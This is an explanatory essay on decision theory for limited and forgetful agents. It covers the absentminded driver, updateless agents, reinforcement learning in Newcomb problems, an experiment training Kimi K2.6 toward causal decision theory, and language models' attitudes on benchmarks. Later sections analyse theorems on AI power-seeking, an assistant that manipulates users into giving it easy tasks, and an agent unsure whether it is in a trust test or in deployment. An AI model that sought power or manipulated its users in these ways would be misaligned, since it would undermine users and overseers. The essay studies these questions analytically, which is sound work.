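Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver will pass two exits that look identical and, on reaching one, cannot remember whether it is the first or the second. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. The driver would like to continue at the first and leave at the second, but can't tell them apart. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

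U(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best policy fixed in advance continues with probability 2/3 and earns 4/3 on average. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent with perfect memory never needs to randomize in a one-player problem such as a POMDP, but a forgetful agent may.

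Whether the driver still wants to follow this policy at a junction depends on how likely that junction is to be the first. Every trip reaches the first junction and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so over many trips, three-fifths of the junctions the driver sees are first junctions. Philosophers call this way of counting "thirding", after the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase the memory of each waking. On waking, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3, and halvers give it 1/2.

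Suppose the driver is a thirder and follows causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only what an act brings about. The driver therefore treats behaviour at the other junction as fixed. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction, given what the driver will probably do at the second, and 1 at the second, for an average of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The options are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the policy.

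A thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) does worse. To this driver, a change of mind here is evidence of the same change at the other junction. Switching to a probability q of continuing seems to be worth

3/5 · (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3q)

which is highest at q = 1/3. But a driver who continues one time in three earns only 1 on average. The calculation counts the second junction twice, because thirding already gives extra weight to trips that reach it. EDT works if the driver is a halver of a suitable kind, for whom arriving at a junction is no news, since every trip includes one. The value of q is then simply 4q − 3q², and the driver stays with 2/3.

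Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons why an AI agent might be in the driver's position, even though computers need not forget. Its designers may forbid it to store private information, or it may run on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. It may also act first in a simulation that tests whether it can be trusted, and later in the real world, without knowing which one it is in.

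### The best policy and the policies that are merely stable

The expected utility of any such forgetful agent is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions. The driver's polynomial has one variable and one peak, but Tewolde and colleagues show that every polynomial, including those with many variables and peaks, corresponds to some problem of this kind. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is therefore NP-hard.

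Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm can even approximate the best payoff to within ε, for every ε > 0, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. This holds even if the agent can't tell any of its decision points apart and no play lasts more than three moves. But if the agent has perfect memory, an algorithm can solve a one-player game in time polynomial in the size of its tree, although the tree may be enormous.

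An agent might settle for a policy that it would not want to change while following it. In a CDT equilibrium, an agent with thirder beliefs could not do better by changing a single action while the rest of its behaviour stayed the same. In an EDT equilibrium, an agent with the suitable kind of halver beliefs could not do better by changing its action probabilities for one situation wherever that situation recurs. The policy that is best in advance is always an equilibrium of both kinds, but some equilibria are worse than that policy.

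If an agent faces only one kind of situation, an EDT equilibrium is the best policy, so finding one is NP-hard in general. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2024) shows that finding one becomes easier if the number of actions in each situation stays below a fixed limit.

| What the agent looks for | Error must be exponentially small | Error may shrink only polynomially |
|---|---|---|
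| Whether a policy can reach a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| EDT equilibrium, with a limited number of actions | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of search problems that always have a solution, because a process of repeated improvement must eventually stop. CLS lies inside PLS and covers improvement in a continuous space. But the process may take exponentially many steps, and complexity theorists believe neither class is solvable in polynomial time.

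The CDT result connects this theory to neural network training. CDT equilibria are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the agent's expected utility, which are the points where no small change in the probabilities gives a first-order improvement. For the driver, the advantage of continuing over leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which has the same sign as the slope of U. Gradient ascent, which takes repeated small steps uphill, therefore moves towards an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning can do this without any beliefs about junctions. If a training method raises the probability of every choice on a trip in proportion to the trip's payoff, p moves on average in the direction of 4 − 6p and ends up near 2/3.

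Hill-climbing can also stop in the wrong place. Suppose two copies each choose a or b without communicating. Both get 2 if they choose a, both get 1 if they choose b, and neither gets anything if they differ. If each chooses a with probability p, the expected payoff is

U(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)²

The slope of the expected payoff is 6p − 2, so training that starts with p below 1/3 moves towards b instead of a and ends at a payoff of 1, half the maximum. CDT has three equilibria here, at p = 0, 1/3 and 1, and the middle one gives the lowest payoff of any policy. EDT has only one, at p = 1, because an EDT equilibrium must do at least as well as any other value of p.

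The match between gradient training and CDT equilibria has other limits. Because training adjusts a network's weights, it may be unable to change one action's probability without changing others, so it can stop at a policy that isn't an equilibrium. A network that reaches an equilibrium need not reason causally, or reason about the problem at all. The match also depends on the agent's choices sharing a single payoff. If each copy's reward reflects only its own success, training can lead to a quite different policy.

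### Bounded updateless agents

Some researchers have tried to design an updateless agent that could run on a real computer. The most detailed attempt is *UDT1.01*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024). The title refers to two versions of updateless decision theory. UDT1.0 picks the action that looks best according to the prior, one situation at a time, while UDT1.1 picks the whole policy at once. The difference matters if the two copies in the game above see different numbers on their screens, so that neither copy's choice determines the other's. Under UDT1.0, each may choose b because it expects the other to, but UDT1.1 chooses a for both.

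With |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions at each of n steps, UDT1.1 has to compare roughly |A| to the power |O|ⁿ policies. For two observations, two actions and ten steps, that is about 10³⁰⁸ policies. Ordinary planning problems have similar numbers of policies, but an agent can solve them by working out the best response to each sequence of observations separately. This fails if a predictor's behaviour in one branch of the future depends on what the agent would do in another. *UDT1.01* describes an extreme case, in which the environment rewards exactly one complete policy and punishes all others.

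Diffractor therefore gives up on handling every environment. Instead, Diffractor plans to assume more structure and climb to a local optimum by improving one choice at a time, as in UDT1.0, without coordinating across branches. According to a later post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the agent evaluates an act by adding up its ordinary effects on the future, its effects on the past, where a predictor foresaw the act, and its effects on other branches, where a predictor asked what the agent would have done. A further term corrects for the past self's expectation that the later self would undervalue early commitments. The agent has only a limited budget for these unusual terms, because Diffractor assumes such cases are rare. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence's index lists only five, so nobody can test how well the algorithm works.

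A bounded updateless agent also has to decide whether to act on mathematical facts it discovers by calculating, a problem the ideal agent avoids because it already knows them all. In one version of the counterfactual mugging, the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega asks for 100 dollars if the digit is odd, and pays 10,000 if it is even, provided the agent would have paid in the odd case. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has good reason to adopt a policy of paying. Once it has worked out that the digit is odd, paying only loses it 100 dollars. It could keep to the policy by ignoring such results, but agents usually calculate in order to act on what they find.

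*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this trade-off has no general solution. In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of such decision theories, objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn the digit and still respond as its past self would have wanted. The post's author agreed but replied that the agent still has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which facts, and its prior at that point may be poor.

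The game of Chicken shows how committing early can go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, gives the other a reason to commit to driving straight. If both foresee this and commit early, they crash. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes the pressure to commit early as a danger for the first very capable AI systems, which might commit before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities.

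One participant in the discussion suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss but not after calculating the digit of pi, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The post's author doubted that the line between calculation and observation is always sharp, and noted that other agents might not restrain themselves this way. The first objection seems minor for an actual program, because its designers can usually tell its inputs from its internal steps. The second is more serious, because the compromise gives up an advantage that a competitor could keep.

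### Reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like problems

Training selects a network's weights before deployment, by how well they do on average. Although this resembles choosing a policy in advance, it often does not produce updateless behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows this for value-based agents, which estimate the reward each action brings and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The paper's environments respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions. For example, a self-driving car may find in random trials that careful driving prevents accidents. But once other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of these cars.

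Bell and colleagues turn Newcomb's problem into a simple learning task. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The full box is worth 10 and the transparent one 5, so the expected rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But at any given p, the agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it takes both more often and p falls. It ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

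They prove a general version of this. If a value-based agent keeps exploring, and if its estimates become accurate and its policy settles, then that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is optimal given the policy. In the game with options a and b, the ratifiable policies are the three CDT equilibria. In Death in Damascus, some agents' policies never settle. Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in one of two cities accordingly, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always favours the city with the higher estimate, apart from occasional exploration, cannot do that.

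Without enough exploration, an agent that starts by always taking one box may never discover that taking both brings more, and so may keep the better policy. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees each individual act with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent then gets more reward after taking one box and can learn to do so. Reinforcement learning is therefore not inherently causal, because it follows whatever connection between individual acts and rewards appears in the agent's experience. This matches CDT only when the prediction depends on the agent's general tendency rather than on the particular act.

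### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

The theorems cover agents that learn the values of actions. Developers usually train language models with methods that directly adjust the probabilities of responses. In August 2026, researchers tested whether such a method has a similar effect. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against other instances of itself. In one prompt, two market stalls can each hold the standard price or cut it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The 32 prompts never used words such as "prisoner" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognized the problem.

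For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. The researchers scored each response by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4)/15, or 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and scores 24/15, or 1.6.

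| Responses that cooperate, of 16 | Score of a cooperator | Score of a defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed group, defectors score 1.13 points more than cooperators, so training makes defection more common, although each new defector lowers the average.

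Some prompts offered a lone defector 10 points instead of 2, which changes the ideal policy. If every copy cooperates with probability p, the expected score is 9p − 8p², which peaks at about 2.5 points when p = 9/16. Some defection therefore improves on full cooperation in these prompts, but training favours defection at every level of cooperation, including below 9/16, where more defection lowers the expected score.

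After 70 steps of training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On 24 of 130 questions about decision-theoretic attitudes, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, while 2 answers changed in the opposite direction. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had originally fitted only EDT. The effect went beyond the trained task, since only 3 of the 24 questions concerned Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or larger groups, and 3 were purely abstract. The trained model had not simply become confused, because it still correctly answered almost 90% of questions about what follows from each theory.

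The wording of a question still made a large difference. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 answers before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. When asked whether LessWrong, whose users mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that problem, it never said yes, before or after training. In its written reasoning, it seemed to persuade itself to agree with the forum.

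The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it cheaply, and commercial developers are unlikely to train models on such obvious Prisoner's Dilemmas. Ordinary training with several agents may involve far more data, but its pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier, and developers might easily override it with other training. Some of the prompts also stated that one copy's choice has no direct effect on the other's, which is true but draws attention to the consideration CDT relies on.

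Defecting against a copy does not always show that an agent follows CDT. Two samples from the same model are separate random draws, so an agent's choice is evidence about its copy's choice only if the agent is unsure of its own tendency to cooperate. Suppose each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a copy that defects alone gets 2 and one that cooperates alone gets −1. If the agent considers every probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 equally likely, its copy cooperates with probability 2/3 given that it cooperates and 1/3 given that it defects. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so even EDT recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating if the agent is confident that it either always cooperates or never does, because its choice then reveals what its copy will do.

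### What models say

The attitude questions come from DTBench, a set of handwritten multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies, first released in an early version in 2024. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, DTBench has another 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of these correctly. The best models can therefore work out what each theory recommends, so mistakes on standard problems are no longer a likely explanation for their attitudes.

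In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have attitudes closer to EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But models that reject CDT do not necessarily accept EDT. When asked 100 times each which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol always chose functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of updateless decision theory. FDT tells an agent to choose as if deciding the output of a calculation that its copies and predictors also run.

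Informal surveys have found similar results. In one from June 2025, every model took one box in Newcomb's problem. In another from early 2026, all seven models did, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Philosophers are much more divided. In a 2020 survey, about 39% took both boxes. The models may have learned their answer from LessWrong, where one-boxing is the usual view. Some called the predictor "Omega", as people on the forum do.

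The 2026 survey also asked what the models would do if the opaque box could hold only 1,001 dollars instead of a million. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT recommends taking both boxes, because their expected value is about 1,010 dollars, compared with about 991 for the opaque box alone. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same values but still took only the opaque box. EDT with those numbers can't explain Grok's choice, but a commitment to one-boxing or an assumption that the predictor never errs could.

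Six of the seven models then answered a question in which smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. All six chose to smoke. A simple form of EDT rules out smoking because it is evidence of having the lesion, but CDT and functional decision theory allow it. Some defenders of EDT argue that a more careful version also allows smoking. Taken together, the answers fit functional decision theory better than CDT or simple EDT.

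The XOR Blackmail problem separates EDT from updateless choice more directly. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner 10,000 dollars. An honest predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by sending 100 dollars. An EDT agent who reads the letter pays, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites. An updateless agent refuses, because an owner who would pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses 199 dollars on average, counting the termites, while an owner who would not pay loses an average of 100.

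The 2026 survey also found that all seven models were thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Combining thirder beliefs with EDT leads to the wrong policy in the absentminded driver problem. The models might avoid this mistake by some other reasoning, but their answers to two famous puzzles do not guarantee that they could solve a problem that combines them.

### What models do

A model may endorse a theory and still not follow it. Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour by having nine models play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When told nothing about similarity, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

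| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Chooses unpredictably at every level, with a slight rise in cooperation |

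Each result is based on only ten samples, but the differences between models are large. GPT 5.4 mini tended to use CDT-style reasoning, treating the other player's choice as something it could not affect, even at 100% similarity. The six models in the first row started to cooperate every time at a similarity between 60% and 80%.

Kundu and colleagues propose a simple model of this behaviour. Both players start with the same policy, and one considers switching. With probability b, the similarity, the other player switches too, and otherwise it keeps the old policy. At b = 0 this gives the usual Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing alone, and at b = 1 it gives the best policy for exact copies. With the payoffs from the stall example, a cooperator who switches to defection expects 2(1 − b) points instead of 1, so cooperation is stable if b is at least one half. If we instead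 assume that players who do not match choose opposite actions, cooperating yields an expected 2b − 1 points and defecting 2 − 2b, which raises the threshold to three-quarters. Different AI models made different assumptions of this kind in their reasoning.

The models cooperated mostly for selfish reasons. An automated classifier found that maximizing their own payoff was an important consideration for all the models at every level of similarity, while the welfare of both players rarely came up. As similarity rose, the models more often argued that similar reasoners will make the same choice, in up to 96% of cases. EDT and functional decision theory support this kind of reasoning, and the models used it in games with a stated payoff rather than in a discussion of philosophy.

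Other results fit less well with any theory. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar they were. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that the similarity score was unavailable. The subject on which the score was based, such as moral dilemmas or science questions, made little or no difference, and Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. An agent following EDT would cooperate only if the score were evidence about the other player's choice in this game, so it would ignore random noise.

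Before its training in August, Kimi showed the same gap between theory and action. When asked about decision theory, it mostly favoured theories that recommend cooperating with a copy. Yet its rate of cooperation varied across prompts, even though all of them said that the other player was the same model. The researchers chose the 32 prompts partly for this variation.

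## What ideal models still predict about limited agents

Large language models depart from the ideal agent in how they update beliefs, look ahead, divide their computation and rank outcomes. Some of these departures are unavoidable because the exact calculations are intractable. Researchers therefore disagree about whether we can learn anything about real systems from the ideal. Some would drop it, while others keep it as a description of behaviour, as a limit that better systems approach, or as the starting point for theorems that also hold for agents far from ideal.

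### The case for dropping the ideal

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that expected utility theory is a poor guide to advanced AI, for three reasons. A rational agent need not be able to rank every pair of options. No system could maximize expected utility in reasonable time for most utility functions. And knowing that a system maximizes some utility function would tell us little, because almost any behaviour fits that description. The paper proposes instead to predict what AI systems will do from how developers train them, from economic and evolutionary pressures, or from the limits on their computation.

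The point about fitting any behaviour, often called the triviality objection, is easy to demonstrate. Take any agent and any history h of its observations and actions, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one this agent would take, and 0 otherwise

The agent maximizes U whatever it does. Even a machine that does nothing maximizes a function of this kind.

The demonstration works only if the utility function may take any form. In the tiger problem, for instance, an agent that opens a door without listening does not maximize its expected payoff. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn this kind of restriction into a measurement. They score a policy π by

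G(π) = P(π | optimizing a random reward function) / P(π | picking a policy at random)

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that assign one action to each state. If optimizing random reward functions produced a given policy once in 10,000 attempts, its score would be about 105. A policy that is optimal only for a contrived reward function gets a low score, because few of the sampled functions lead to it. A stricter version of the measure samples sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, so a good policy has to take several steps to reach one.

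Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small worlds of this size, computed good policies for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the two groups. Its most useful feature was whether the policy gets stuck repeating a single state, which good policies seldom do. They also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems, applying the training penalty either to every token or to only a few. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their activations, even on problems from a different collection. But that experiment detects how a model was trained, which is weak evidence about whether the model has a goal. The score also depends on which reward functions one samples.

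### Behaving as if

An ideal model might still describe an agent's behaviour even if the agent never does the ideal calculation. The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defended rational models of the mind this way. Birds fly without doing aerodynamics, and people might likewise behave as if they had calculated the best response. If so, the intractability of the calculation would be a problem only for the theorist.

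van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that something must still produce the behaviour. If the function from situations to best responses is NP-hard, then no known physical process can compute it quickly on every input, assuming that P ≠ NP. They consider five things that "as if" might mean.

| What produces the behaviour | Why intractability remains a problem |
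|---|---|
| A physical process that computes nothing | Nobody has found a physical system that solves NP-hard problems efficiently, despite claims about soap bubbles and proteins |
| An unconscious algorithm unlike textbook probability | NP-hardness rules out every fast algorithm, whatever its form |
| Answers that evolution or learning worked out in advance | People deal with an unlimited variety of new situations |
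| A heuristic | It gives different answers from the ideal function on infinitely many inputs |
| An approximation with guaranteed accuracy | Many of these functions are also intractable to approximate |

The third row applies to amortization. A chess network cannot store an answer for every position, so it has to generalize, and the hardness results limit how well it can do so on arbitrary inputs.

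van Rooij and colleagues do not give up on as-if explanations. They propose restricting the ideal function to the inputs an agent normally meets. A bird cannot fly in every conceivable storm, but it can fly in ordinary weather. On a restricted set of inputs, a tractable function may match the ideal one exactly, although the two must differ on infinitely many inputs elsewhere. An as-if explanation then becomes a claim with a stated range. The counter in the repeated tiger game, for example, matches an ideal agent at the original accuracy of listening but not at a much lower one.

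Their objection to heuristics seems too strict. They argue that when a heuristic and the ideal function give different answers, only one can describe what the agent does. But a description that fails in some cases can still be useful if we know roughly which ones. They themselves accept an intractable model as a working hypothesis, as long as someone eventually finds out what the agent really computes.

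### The ideal as a limit

An ideal heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins turns half the heat it takes in into work, and no real engine running between those temperatures can do better. Ideal agents provide the same kind of bound. For example, no agent can average a reward of more than about 5.2 in the single-round tiger problem. None of the objections so far rule out this use of the ideal, because it doesn't assume that any real system comes close to the bound.

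Some people further claim that capable systems will come close to the ideal. A commenter called gsastry argues on the AI Alignment Forum that an agent that falls for money pumps is to that extent less capable, so advanced agents will act more like ideal ones. Levine (2026) similarly argues that because money pumps penalize cyclical preferences, competition may eventually favour agents that look like utility maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. However, Levine considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback.

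The argument also has a gap. Johan Gustafsson's money-pump defence of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the most extensive so far, begins with completeness and derives the other axioms from it. Suppose an agent violates completeness because it cannot rank a mountain holiday against a seaside one, even when $10 is added to either. It starts with the mountain holiday plus $10, trades it for the seaside holiday, and then trades that for the mountain holiday without the $10. Each trade seemed acceptable, but the agent has lost $10.

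Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Elliott Thornley, which Sami Petersen has developed formally. The agent can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the mountain holiday plus $10, it would refuse the plain mountain holiday. This agent avoids the money pump without ranking mountains against the seaside, but it has to remember its earlier choices.

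Competition might also reward advantages besides avoiding sure losses. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent one of the two holidays, and it may then swap for the other kind plus $10. Whichever holiday it gets, it has no preference between keeping and swapping, so it may keep what it has. But always swapping would give it the same even chance of mountains or seaside, plus $10. An agent that chose its policy in advance would therefore swap whichever holiday it got, and it could do so without a view about which kind is better. Competition may therefore reward coordination between choices, which doesn't require a complete ranking of all outcomes.

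The pressure towards consistency also depends on how much inconsistency harms the agent. To exploit an inconsistency, somebody has to notice it and be able to profit from it, and removing it may take more computation than it saves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and only limited benefits.

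A perfectly consistent agent can have narrow goals. A chess program that considers only legal moves can be extremely hard to beat and have no preferences about anything beyond the board. A utility function can also rank the agent's actions, not just their results, for example by giving any unlawful action a very low value. The consistency axioms allow all of these preferences, so predictions that a strong AI would try to gain control of the world need a further premise about what it values.

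Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend building AI systems as tools whose preferences apply only within a task. They warn that giving a general assistant a separate reward function for each task would not achieve this. If the assistant adds up its rewards across tasks, it gains by persuading its users to give it easy tasks.

The ideal may also be a limit in another sense. Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience that includes a limit on the agent's computation. The agent can hold only beliefs from some manageable family of distributions, and it adopts the one closest to the exact posterior in KL divergence. For example, it might be limited to keeping a separate belief about each of several hidden processes, as small transformers do early in training. If the family contains every distribution, the update becomes Bayes' rule.

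The agent's goal is a distribution g over the observations it would like to receive, and it prefers actions that make its observations unsurprising under g. This is expected utility maximization with a utility of log g(x) for each observation x. The theory adds a bonus for actions that the agent expects to be informative, as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. So a theory designed for limited agents keeps much of the structure of ideal decision theory, and we can state exactly where it departs.

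### Power-seeking without optimality

Some predictions about ideal agents also hold for agents that are not ideal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and others proved that for most reward functions, in environments with certain symmetries, the optimal policy keeps a range of options available. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many agents that do not optimize.

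In a simplified game of Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, and if he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, two for each value that death can have. The table shows the probability that each kind of agent survives.

| Decision rule | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 |
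|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose with probability proportional to exp(utility) | 0.007 | 0.993 | nearly 1 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Choose at random among all outcomes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The fourth rule is a form of satisficing. It never makes death more likely than survival, although in four of the six orders the two are equally likely. Every row averages two-thirds because two of the three outcomes require staying alive, and each outcome comes up equally often over the six orders if an agent's choice depends only on the utilities.

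Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. Here the parameters are the three utilities. Suppose that every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that favour B, and that no two settings lead to the same rearrangement. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. If staying alive makes 500 times as many outcomes available as dying, the ratio is at least 500 to 1. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always chooses death, whatever its parameters, because that agent is not retargetable.

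In this work, an agent "seeks power" if it moves to states from which it could do well under many different reward functions. Pac-Man does this by dodging a ghost. Gaining money or influence over people could also count, but the theorem does not show that any particular AI system would do so.

The word "most" refers to a count that gives every rearrangement of the parameters equal weight, but developers do not choose reward functions by shuffling values at random. For example, nearly all possible strings of a thousand characters are gibberish, so for most rearrangements of a reward function over those strings, the best string is gibberish. This does not make gibberish a likely result of training a language model, because developers choose rewards that favour readable text, and the model's earlier training favours it too.

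The prediction also depends on which rewards one rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts with a choice of five actions. Suppose only climbing down a ladder keeps the player alive. If one rearranges the rewards for the five actions, most arrangements favour one of the other four, and the player dies. If one rearranges the rewards for what is on the screen a thousand steps later, most arrangements favour a screen that only a living player can reach, so the player climbs down.

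For a trained system, retargetability is a property of the training process. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so no reward function can direct it to the other rooms. Better methods can find those rooms, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. This is plausible, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks. But the same flexibility should help developers find settings that avoid power-seeking, even if they are a minority. Power-seeking is a greater danger if developers cannot predict which goals their rewards will produce. They often can't, because a trained network may not pursue its reward once deployed.

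### The world-model theorem

An agent's competence can also imply that it knows about its environment, without implying that it is rational. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment. They do not assume that the agent has consistent preferences or calculates expected utilities.

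Their environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and at least two actions. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to some next state never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ is its relative failure rate. An algorithm can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

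|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode a fairly accurate model if it does so on very long goals. Rare events are an exception. In the last row, the error could be almost five times the event's probability, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about that event.

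The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a faulty lock opens on 30% of attempts. The agent has to try it 20 times, and its first action commits it either to the goal that the lock opens at most k times or to the goal that it opens more than k times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when k = 5 (58%), and the first is more likely to succeed when k = 6 (61%). An optimal agent therefore changes its choice at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 6/20, or 0.3. The error arises because an imperfect agent may change at a slightly different point.

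These goals effectively test an agent's knowledge of the environment's probabilities, so the finding that an agent must encode those probabilities to do well is less surprising than it first seems. Many useful agents never face such goals. Richens and colleagues note that the proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals, and that other kinds of tasks would probably work too. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%.

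The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind put no limits on the probabilities of its actions' effects. The same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. This exception depends on an agent's goals, not on how it chooses, so a chess network is not exempt merely because it plays well without search.

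Researchers use the term "world model" for many different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several, including predictive models of how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, a world model is a set of transition probabilities that one can calculate from the agent's policy. The agent need not store these probabilities in its activations or use them to plan. A table that listed a good action for every goal and history would also contain a world model in this sense.

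The theorem still goes beyond an as-if description. Classical representation theorems assign beliefs and utilities to an agent from its choices, but these beliefs may be false. One could even assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they know the agent's goals and assume that it is good at achieving them. Levine points out that if neither the goals nor the beliefs are known, behaviour alone cannot determine both, because many combinations would lead to the same choices.

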